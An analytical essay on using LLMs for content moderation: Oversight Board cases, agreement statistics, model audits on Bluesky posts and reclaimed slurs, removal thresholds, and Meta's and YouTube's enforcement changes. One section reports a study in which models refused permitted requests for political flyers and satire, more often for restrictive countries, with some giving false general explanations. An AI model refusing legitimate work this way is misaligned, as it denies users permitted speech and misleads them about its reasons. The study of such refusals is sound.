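An LLM that followed the 2021 policy would have removed the video as well, and a more capable model would have done so more reliably. A platform can prepare for such cases by letting the model return an "escalate" label under set conditions. The Board similarly recommended public criteria for when human reviewers should escalate content, specifically covering footage of large political protests.

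### When the reviewer cannot see enough

Sometimes the missing context is in the same post. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina published a political poem as a carousel, a post that readers swipe through image by image. Meta's software flagged one image that contained two slurs and sent it to a reviewer, who could see only that image and removed it. A second reviewer upheld the decision. When Meta's policy experts reviewed the post again, they could see the whole carousel. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and recommended that Meta show reviewers the full carousel.

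Meta also wrongly removed an image from a Brazilian carousel about older lesbian couples. Two of the nine images contained a slur that the writer was using with pride, but the one Meta removed did not, according to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*. Replacing the reviewer with an LLM would fix neither error unless the platform also gave it different input.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) describes five removals that Meta conceded were wrong. The posts were a Greek drag queen's comments about her own walk and clothes, a video a Turkish speaker filmed of himself in Berlin, an affectionate greeting between friends in Ecuador, a rap battle in the United States, and an Indian video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. His surname is also the name of a Dalit caste, which others have used as an insult and many Dalits have reclaimed,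 so a rule that banned the word outright would make it impossible to name him.

Meta's policy allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, if the intention is clear. All five posts date from 2025, before Meta announced its wide rollout of LLMs, so they show what the new systems have to improve on.

Missing context causes errors in the other direction too. In February 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to dehumanize Black people. A post can be racist in this way without using a banned word. People can also misread violent language, as well as slurs, by taking it literally. Meta took down an Iranian post with the slogan "death to Khamenei", which protesters commonly use to express opposition. Gizmodo reported that the Board was concerned human moderators might make disproportionately many errors when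 judging violent rhetoric.

### How often people agree

Three moderators separately decided that an Instagram post about reclaiming Arabic slurs was hate speech, even though the post explained its purpose. After escalating it for internal review, Meta concluded that it broke no rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), removing it was a clear error. Meta couldn't explain how all three moderators had gone wrong, because it did not require them to record their reasons. Measuring agreement among the three would not have revealed the error, because they all made the same decision.

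Usually, though, researchers rely on agreement for lack of anything better. Willner's figure of about 40% agreement among twelve colleagues comes from memory. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent measurement, based on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled the disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81.

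Kappa corrects for luck. Suppose two people each mark 10% of posts as violations, completely at random. They will agree on 82% of posts, mostly because both leave the same posts alone. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people in this example actually agreed on 91% of posts, kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

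A kappa of 0.81 is high by the usual conventions, but many of the 4,000 posts were easy to agree on. They included 1,000 from verified organizations such as universities and news media, none of which Majumdar and colleagues found unsafe, and 1,000 random posts, of which they found only 2.7% unsafe. When two of the researchers judged which of two LLMs had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27. The researchers are not professional moderators, who might have done better, and having four options (either model, both or neither) made agreement harder. Still, the drop is large, and I would expect professionals to show some of it too.

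When people disagree about how to judge a post, a model's accuracy score depends partly on whose votes supply the reference answers. Suppose a test has 100 posts, 80 of them easy and 20 on which people are evenly split, and the reference answers come from one small group's votes. Two models get all the easy posts right, but one matches the group on 10 of the other 20 and scores 90%, while the other matches it on 15 and scores 95%. The five-point difference measures how closely each model agrees with that group, and a different group of equally competent annotators could reverse the order.

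In the Bluesky study, the researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations and considered about 84% of them unsafe, which gave Bluesky's own system a precision of 0.83. But Bluesky's human moderators had assigned three of the nine types of label, and they work from internal rules that the company doesn't publish, so the researchers may be the ones who were wrong about some of the disputed posts. A test would be more informative if it reported accuracy separately for posts on which annotators were unanimous and posts on which they were split.

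### How often models agree

Two LLMs given the same policy can also reach different decisions. Majumdar and colleagues gave several current models Bluesky's label definitions, the principles behind them and detailed enforcement rules. The table shows how four systems did on the 1,000 random posts.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
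| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

The models found far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky did, but also flagged many harmless ones. About two-thirds of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong by the researchers' standard, compared with under half of Gemini's. Fewer than 30 of the posts were harmful, so the exact figures could easily change. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, however, all the models had precision of 87% or 88% and recall of at least 96%. A platform that tested the models only on past violations would have seen little difference between them.

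The study also looked at why models disagree. Gemma 4 and another downloadable model, Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. Their agreement on the already moderated posts was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. When one of them called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions. This resembles a disagreement between two human reviewers. The researchers themselves agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of these cases.

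*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), an earlier comparison, used far more text. It tested seven systems on identical hate speech, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective API, a Google classifier that many websites have used. The test used 1.3 million synthetic sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Some systems flagged sentences that others accepted, and these inconsistencies were especially large for certain demographic groups. PsyPost reports that Mistral's two systems were the strictest.

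Synthetic sentences let researchers change only the target of an insult, which helps them find unequal treatment, but these sentences lack the context that makes real posts hard to judge. The systems tested are also old by now. Unequal treatment is still a practical concern, because Meta may have changed which groups its hate speech rule protects best when it reportedly moved its reviewing from Gemini to Muse Spark.

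### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs test the use of context more directly than most content, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. Their majority vote, which served as the reference answer, classified about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

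Chance and Chang tested four systems built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They compared these with Perspective API, which Google is retiring, and with four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat.

None of the systems agreed well with the communities. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Results were best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, where every system except Llama 3, which reached 0.04, did worse than chance. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right on 59% of the posts, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after extra instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the general-purpose ones.

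Some of these failures come from using tools for tasks they weren't designed for. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots. Llama Guard 3 reports only whether a text is safe and which hazard it contains. The audit counted "unsafe" as "derogatory", but a post that uses a reclaimed slur can be unsafe for another reason. This mismatch doesn't explain GPT-4o's failures, because Chance and Chang asked it directly whether the use was derogatory.

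Steering the models by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt raised F1 scores by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but lowered them for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered because their outputs did not vary with the prompt.

ShieldGemma's score rose because the model became more lenient overall. It outputs a probability that a text breaks the policy. After Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They found that the model was no better at distinguishing the two uses and was more likely to miss real abuse.

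The models' stated reasons changed more than their decisions. When the prompt included the definitions, their explanations mentioned "identity" and "camaraderie" whatever the slur, and dropped the more specific observations they had made before. The word "reclamatory", which came from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*. A platform that asks a model to justify its decisions in the policy's terms should expect fluent justifications even for wrong decisions.

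Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the contextual judgement the task requires. I think the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the tested systems did badly. The general-purpose models are from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment tried only one set of definitions, with no worked examples. The steered prompt also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the community in question, as the annotators had to. The original prompt did not, so part of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than the definitions.

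If so, the result points to a problem for platforms, because whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking. A company could give the model this information only by collecting or guessing users' race and sexuality, and many users would object to that more than to an occasional wrongful removal. A platform could instead leave up ambiguous uses unless the post targets somebody, which would protect more reclaimed speech but let through more abuse.

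Fixed categories seem to be a lasting weakness of some safety models. When Majumdar and colleagues tested the newer Llama Guard 4 on the random Bluesky posts, it reached an F1 of only 0.14 with its own categories. Putting Bluesky's policy in the prompt raised this to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of the general-purpose model Meta made it from.

### Languages that companies serve badly

Platforms have made much worse errors than these in languages with few reviewers. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, Facebook had two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015, while people in Myanmar were using the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

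Meta's best-documented failure in Arabic was removing too much. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) returns to the leaked error rate of 77% for terrorism detection. This is presumably the share of removals that were wrong, or about three in four. It cannot be the share of all nonviolent Arabic posts that the algorithms deleted, because hardly any would have been left. An error rate of 77% among removals would be terrible precision, but it doesn't show how many people lost posts or how much real terrorist content the algorithms missed.

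LLMs could help with both failures. They can read languages for which a company has few reviewers and no labelled examples. Meta claims that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and understand regional code words, slang and niche subcultures. Its example is a fake shop that the system recognized by its use of a real logo, low prices and suspicious web address. This is good evidence that the system can catch scams, but little evidence of how well it recognizes slurs in Hindi.

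Accuracy data for each language would settle the matter. In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of hate speech enforcement in a form that allowed comparison across languages. By June 2026 Meta had launched a first version of a new system for measuring precision but had not shared any data from it. Four of the five posts in the Board's June decision were in languages other than English. Five posts selected by the Board can't establish an error rate, but they show which languages need measuring.

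The outside tests described so far do not fill this gap. CoPE's developers tested only in English, and all 300 posts in the slur audit are in English too. A good test would need native speakers to write or choose the cases, because translated English examples would miss the local usages that cause trouble. "Cholo", the word in the Ecuadorian greeting, can be affectionate in one Spanish-speaking place and contemptuous in another.

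### What models refuse to write

A model may also treat countries differently because of their politics. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, an Oversight Board study published in July 2026, tested ten models from six companies by asking them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The requests covered five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). All requests were in English and came from an address in Australia.

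The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of the requests about the permissive ones. Rates varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%. Some explanations for refusing were plainly false as general rules. Claude refused all five times it was asked to write a flyer against Xi Jinping, once extending the refusal to "any other political leader", but wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump.

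The Board does not know the cause. Developers may have trained some models to be careful, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data. Laws alone don't explain it well, since Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten despite its strong protection of speech. The models refused requests that involved violence, and requests for a political opinion, at about the same rate for both groups.

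This study measured what models would write, not how they moderate, so a model that won't write a flyer against the King of Thailand might still correctly label such a flyer as allowed. The result does give platforms a reason to check. They could do this simply by taking posts that criticize a leader, changing only the name and the country, and seeing whether the labels change. I would want this test done before a model decided cases like the Iranian slogan.

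The study also shows that people and models can agree very well when the labelling question is narrow, such as whether the tested model wrote the flyer. A 12-billion-parameter version of CoPE sorted 13,524 responses into refusals and answers, with separate criteria for each type of request. It matched human decisions 97% of the time on a held-out sample, and the humans agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

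### Which cases reach a person

At Facebook in 2016, complaints went first to front-line reviewers in Dublin, Hyderabad, Austin and Menlo Park, whom the company trained to use as little discretion as possible. If a removal caused more complaints, regional managers reviewed it, and continued controversy could bring it to a group of senior executives, as Toh describes. Only those executives could overrule the policy, so Facebook tended to find its mistakes when people protested.

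An LLM could escalate before anyone complains, if it could tell which of its decisions were doubtful. A team can simply ask the model how confident it is and send the uncertain cases to people. This works if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that among the decisions the model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. But a stated confidence is generated text, just as a stated reason is, and nothing guarantees that it matches the error rate. The team has to check it against cases with known answers, separately for each rule and language. (Where to set the threshold depends on the costs of each kind of error.)

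Even a model that is well calibrated on average can be confidently wrong about the cases in this section. A model will be unsure about the greeting from Ecuador only if it has learned that "cholo" has a friendly use. If it has learned only the insult, it will classify the comment as a violation with high confidence. A reviewer who has never been to Ecuador has the same problem.

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for asking a person. Chance and Chang showed the models each post three times, and Llama 3, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave practically identical explanations each time. They point out that this shows only that a model is decisive, because its repeated answers are not independent opinions.

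Comparing two different models is more promising. Gemma and Qwen disagreed on posts that people also disagreed on, and a platform would want a person to see those posts. Using two models costs more, and it fails when they share a blind spot, as most of the audited systems apparently did with the n-word.

So a platform also needs reasons to escalate other than low model confidence. Chance and Chang suggest sending whole categories of content to people when the meaning depends on who is speaking. Other triggers could be footage of a protest, a very large audience, a severe penalty such as the loss of an account, or a user's claim on appeal that an exception applies. Having people review a random sample of high-confidence decisions would help find mistakes that these triggers miss.

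Sending a case to a person is only useful if that person has expertise or context the model lacked. Three human reviewers wrongly judged the Arabic post to be hate speech, and two reviewers in turn misjudged the Argentine poem. Meta corrected both decisions after people with more expertise looked at them, and those who reviewed the poem could also see the rest of the post. A hurried contractor given the same rule and cropped image as the model would add cost and delay, and might create a false impression that the decision had been properly checked.

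Expert attention is scarce, so platforms have to ration it, and Meta's cross-check programme shows how that can go wrong. Cross-check gave posts by selected users an extra review before Meta enforced its rules against them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, many of them celebrities and politicians, and that some were in practice exempt from enforcement. In one 2019 case, the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Meta removed them.

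There is some reason to give prominent accounts a second review. A wrongful removal from a news organization affects many readers, and Meta was making so many decisions that even a very low error rate would produce a great many mistakes. But the Oversight Board reviewed cross-check in 2022 and found that it served business interests more than human rights. Posts that Meta had already identified as violations stayed up for more than five days on average while they waited for review, and most people who see a post see it within that time.

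The Board recommended giving priority to speech that matters for human rights, such as journalism, and hiding severe violations while they awaited review. By then, Meta had also begun selecting ordinary users' posts for extra review, using factors such as topic sensitivity and the likelihood of a mistake. This selection would have given the news page in Colombia a better chance than a list of famous people did. An LLM could make such selection much cheaper by reading every post the system is about to remove and looking for signs of protest, quotation or art. It would still miss posts whose other meaning it failed to recognize.

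## The costs of wrongful removals and missed violations

Meta's cross-check program left some violations online for days so that Meta would make fewer mistakes in moderating prominent accounts. Every platform makes tradeoffs like this, usually without stating them. A platform that removes more of the posts it is unsure about catches more violations but also takes down more posts that broke no rule. How many of these uncertain posts it should remove depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

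### When to remove a doubtful post

Suppose a model estimates that a post has a probability p of breaking a rule, and that its estimates are calibrated. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (removing a harmless post) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (leaving up a violation). Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the better choice when

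(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the platform should remove some posts that are probably harmless. If the wrongful removal is four times as bad instead, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the platform should leave up some posts that probably break the rule.

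The threshold for removing suspected child abuse material should be low. A missed image lets people keep sharing the record of a crime against a real child, and it may leave the abuser undiscovered. If the platform wrongly removes a family's beach photo, the family is upset but can get the photo back. Political insults call for a high threshold because a minister who receives hundreds a day is not much worse off for one more, while a wrongful removal silences someone's criticism of the government.

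The penalty matters as well as the subject. Wrongly removing a suspected abuse image does little harm, but wrongly closing the account and reporting its owner to the police could ruin an innocent person's life. A platform therefore needs a much higher threshold for reporting the owner than for removing the same image.

Platforms can also pay a person to review a post. Suppose a miss costs 4, a wrongful removal costs 1, and a review costs 0.3 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the post violates policy, leaving it up has a lower expected cost than a review only when p is below 0.075, and removing it does only when p is above 0.7. Posts in between should go to a reviewer. If a post has ten times the audience and both errors cost ten times as much, the threshold of 0.2 doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. But a review that still costs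 0.3 is now worthwhile whenever p is between about 0.01 and 0.97. This is the argument for escalating posts with very large audiences. It is weaker if the reviewer is often wrong, as the reviewers of the Argentine poem were.

Nobody has measured these costs well, and people will disagree about them. The formula is still useful because a platform that sets a threshold has implicitly chosen a cost ratio. LLMs make that choice easier to overlook. A classifier gives a score, so somebody has to pick a threshold, but a team that asks an LLM for a yes or a no never picks one, and the model's tendency to flag too much or too little takes its place.

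### Why rare violations lead to many mistakes

Most posts break no rule, which makes high precision hard to achieve. Suppose that 0.1% of a million posts, or 1,000, are violations. A model with 90% recall removes 900 of them. If it also removes 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, it makes 999 wrongful removals. Its precision is 900 / (900 + 999), or about 47%, so more than half of its removals are wrong even though it leaves up 99.9% of harmless posts.

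If 1% of posts were violations, the same model would have a precision of about 90%. If 0.01% were, its precision would be about 8%. To reach 90% when 0.1% of posts are violations, the model would have to flag only one harmless post in 10,000, a tenth as many as before. (These are shares of posts. Meta's prevalence figures are shares of views, so they can't go straight into this calculation.)

A company can easily miss this effect in testing. If half the posts in a test set are violations, the model in the example has a precision of 99.9%. The effect probably explains much of why the LLMs in the Bluesky study were so much more precise on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which broke the rules, than on random posts. Likewise, a model that is well calibrated on a test set full of violations will be overconfident on live posts, so a threshold of 0.8 will let through far more mistakes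 than intended.

Because of this effect, a platform can also raise its precision without improving its model, by having the model act only on posts that users report. Those posts are much more likely to be violations than posts in general, so a smaller share of removals will usually be mistakes. The gain is smaller than the formula suggests, because the harmless posts people report tend to look bad, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary harmless posts. The model also misses every violation that nobody reports.

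### YouTube removes more, 2020

Platforms rarely publish experiments on how much content to remove. But large companies have twice changed their approach abruptly enough for outsiders to compare the figures before and after.

In March 2020 the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. The company let its software remove more videos without a human check instead of limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle. According to YouTube's enforcement report, it removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements after appeal rose from about 41,000 to 161,000.

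Removals almost doubled while reinstatements almost quadrupled, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, presumably those where they had the best case, so the figures don't imply that half of all removals were wrong. But creators chose which removals to appeal in both quarters, so a change this large is hard to explain unless precision fell.

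The additional removals appear to have been mistaken more often than the average removal, so the average understates the harm of the change. If the old appeals had continued at the old rate, the change led to about 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements, which means roughly three in four of the additional appeals succeeded. This is consistent with the threshold rule. When a platform lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.2, every post it newly removes has a probability of violation between those two numbers, and many of those posts will not break the rules.

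YouTube knew it would make more mistakes. It accepted lower accuracy particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where missed violations are very harmful, and removals in those areas more than tripled. To make each mistake less harmful to creators, in most cases it did not issue strikes, warnings that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. By September it was bringing reviewers back.

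The software of 2020 was much weaker than a current LLM, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen now. YouTube's decision about strikes is easier to apply today. A platform that gives a new system more freedom to remove posts can temporarily reduce the penalties.

### Meta removes less, 2025

Five years later, Meta made the opposite choice. In January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta would limit its automated filters to the most serious violations and act on less severe ones only after a report. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

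Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of pieces of content a day at the time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the company's responses. It audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes, gave some classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required more than one layer of review before a removal. It kept proactively hiding bullying and some other harmful content for teenagers, which amounts to giving missed violations more weight relative to wrongful removals for that audience.

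Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter, they were down by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Removals fell steeply too. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that removals for hateful content, at 3.4 million, were the lowest since 2018. Engadget also points out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the 50% reduction in mistakes. The calculation matters because a company that removes half as much at the same precision also makes half as many mistakes. The trade publication Social Media Today made the same objection later in the year, and Meta's own *False Positive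 Volume* (2025) states that the number of mistakes rises with the number of removals even if precision stays the same. A 75% cut in mistakes is large enough that precision in the United States probably did improve, but Meta's early reports gave the change in mistakes without a precision figure to confirm it.

Meta's proactive detection also fell, by 12% for bullying and harassment and 7% for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, as Social Media Today reported. By the third quarter, the drop for bullying had reached 20%.

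Meta reported that users saw most types of violation about as often as before. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because people shared more of it and partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes. It rose again in the second quarter, and Meta attributed that increase to the changes alone. By the third quarter it had reached 0.19–0.20%, although Meta had also changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It then fell to 0.15–0.16% after Meta adjusted its proactive detection, which suggests that detection had been making a difference and that the tradeoff Zuckerberg described was real, at least for violent content.

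Prevalence is an average over everything people view, so it can stay flat while things get much worse for a small group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, looked at one such group. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Its main finding was that violent threats and hate had quadrupled.

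That is true of the counts, but the sample also grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Meta had begun recommending political content again, so more people saw these pages and commented on them. Measured per comment, the change is smaller.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
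|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate rose by about 70% per comment, while bullying did not rise. Someone who receives threats may care more that their number quadrupled, regardless of how many other comments people wrote. The rate is the better measure for judging enforcement, and a 70% increase is still substantial.

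LLMs labelled the comments for the study, and people who checked the labels found about 79% of them accurate. This figure presumably describes only the comments that the models flagged. They flagged about 24,000 in the first period, whereas misjudging 21% of harmless comments would have led them to flag more than 400,000. An error rate of 21% among flagged comments could distort the counts but would not easily produce a 70% rise, unless the models erred much more often in one period than in the other.

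The study cannot show how much of the rise came from weaker enforcement, because Meta changed its rules, filters and recommendations at the same time, in the month when a new president took office. Meta disputed the conclusions and told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. The rise and Meta's claim could both be true, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

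Ynetnews also gives figures from Meta's transparency reports that allow a rough estimate of how many correct removals Meta gave up to make fewer mistakes. Automated systems removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, a drop of 17.8 million. User reports made up little of the difference, rising from 3 million to 3.5 million. If two in ten of the earlier removals were mistakes, the top of Meta's estimate, that would be 7 million mistakes. Even if Meta eliminated all of them, the other 10.8 million removals it stopped making were correct.

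On these assumptions, the change was worthwhile only if a wrongful removal does at least one and a half times as much harm as a miss. If one in ten removals was a mistake, it must do at least four times as much. The required ratio could be lower, because Meta turned off its least accurate systems first and its new rules permitted some of what it used to remove. Many people would accept a ratio like that for insults, but it is much harder to defend for threats.

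### What Meta's precision figures leave out

In December 2025 Meta began publishing worldwide figures for its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, and averages of around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. On Instagram, mistakes fell from up to 13 in every 100 removals to about 8, a considerable improvement if the mix of removals stayed the same.

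Meta also stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. The figure is correct but flattering, because nearly all posts are harmless and never at risk of removal. The counts give a better idea of the scale. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta estimated more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that third quarter, which together come to more than half a million a day.

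When Meta samples items to measure precision, two people may label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. The measurement covers most enforcement actions but not yet all, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025).

A sample of removals can't contain any violation that Meta missed. A platform that removed only the thousand most blatant posts would have nearly perfect precision and do almost nothing for its users. Raising a threshold usually raises precision because it limits removals to clearer violations, so the figures since January 2025 would probably have looked good even if none of Meta's models had improved. Judging the system also requires estimating recall, which means sampling posts that the system left alone. Violations are so rare that reviewers would have to label a great many of these posts to find a few. Prevalence is only a partial substitute, because it can rise when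 enforcement gets worse or when people post more violations, as Meta says happened with violent content in the first half of 2026.

The overall figure also depends mostly on spam. In a quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook and on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision. The combined figure is about 91%, which barely reflects the poor result for violent posts. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm when it estimates the number of mistakes, but its headline figure is one average per platform. Meta also samples content in several languages and is confident that the result is globally representative, but a global average could look just as good if the system did very badly in Amharic.

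Precision also gives every wrongful removal the same weight, whether the post was a joke or a report of a massacre. Since reviewers label the sample according to Meta's policies, a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct. The Colombian protest video broke the hate speech rule, so removing it would have slightly improved Facebook's precision, even though the Oversight Board ordered the company to restore it.

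### Whether LLMs make fewer mistakes than people

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better model can reduce both, and Meta claims that its LLMs do. In May 2025 it said it was "beginning to see" LLMs outperform people in some policy areas. In March 2026 it reported that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

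The broadest claim came from Meta in November 2026, after employees had told the Guardian that AI moderation was "a mess". Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). It had already given the same two numbers in June, when the Financial Times reported on the rollout (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). Either the later tests produced identical results or Meta was repeating the earlier ones.

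It isn't clear what the 13% refers to. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 removals, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. LLMs that find 10% more violations make 990 correct removals. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, the LLMs make 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, and the LLMs make about 94 wrongful removals. Mistakes might also include missed violations. If there were 1,500 violations in all, the human reviewers missed 600 and made 700 mistakes of both kinds. A 13% reduction leaves 609. The LLMs miss 510 violations, so the other 99 mistakes are wrongful removals.

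| Reading of the claim | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| LLMs, 13% fewer wrongful removals | 990 | 87 | 91.9% |
| LLMs, 13% lower rate per removal | 990 | 94 | 91.3% |
| LLMs, 13% fewer mistakes of both kinds | 990 | 99 | 90.9% |

On every reading, the LLMs find more violations than people do without making more wrongful removals. But their precision is only between one and two percentage points higher, and on the last reading almost nobody who posts something harmless would notice a difference. People who would otherwise have seen the violations benefit more.

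The average also hides variation. If the systems did as well on sexual solicitation as Meta reported in March, they must have done worse than 13% and 10% elsewhere, and they could be worse than people for some rules or languages. Meta's statement doesn't break down the results by rule or language. It also doesn't describe the test posts, and a test with a high share of violations would make wrongful removals look rarer than they are in live use.

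Employees told the Guardian that the models struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. These accounts are compatible with Meta's average, because staff hear mostly about the failures, and a system that is slightly better overall can be clearly worse on the difficult cases that reach them. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the models' rates of wrongful removals and missed violations for each policy and language, alongside the same rates for human reviewers.

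### Mistakes that happen together

Even if an LLM and a team of reviewers have the same error rate, their mistakes may be distributed very differently. Suppose 1,000 people post nearly the same joke, and each post has a 10% chance of being wrongly removed. If many reviewers judge the posts separately and their errors are independent, they will remove about 100 posts, and almost always between 80 and 120. A single model will tend to make the same decision each time, so it may get nearly all of them right or wrongly remove hundreds.

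The correlation between errors, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if an error on one post says nothing about the next and 1 if the model gets either all the posts right or all of them wrong. With an error rate e and n posts, the standard deviation of the batch's error rate is

√[ e(1 − e)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ]

In a batch of 1,000 posts with an expected error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the batch's error rate is about 1 percentage point if the errors are independent. It rises to nearly 7 points if the correlation between errors is 0.05, and to about 21 points if it is 0.5. When errors are correlated, a larger batch doesn't help much, because the standard deviation can't fall below √[ρe(1 − e)], where ρ is the correlation and e is the expected error rate.

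Human reviewers' errors aren't independent either. Facebook trained its reviewers to remove the napalm photo, and three moderators misjudged the same Arabic post. But reviewers differ in what they know and how they read, and although this inconsistency is usually a weakness, it somewhat limits how far a shared misunderstanding spreads. Replacing many reviewers with one model removes that limit. Meta's models learn from past human decisions, so they may also pick up the errors that most reviewers shared and repeat them far more consistently than the reviewers did.

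The 1,000 wrongly removed posts may also come from the same people. If the model misreads a phrase that mostly one community uses, it removes that community's posts all at once, perhaps during an election or a war. This concentration would barely show in an average precision of 91%.

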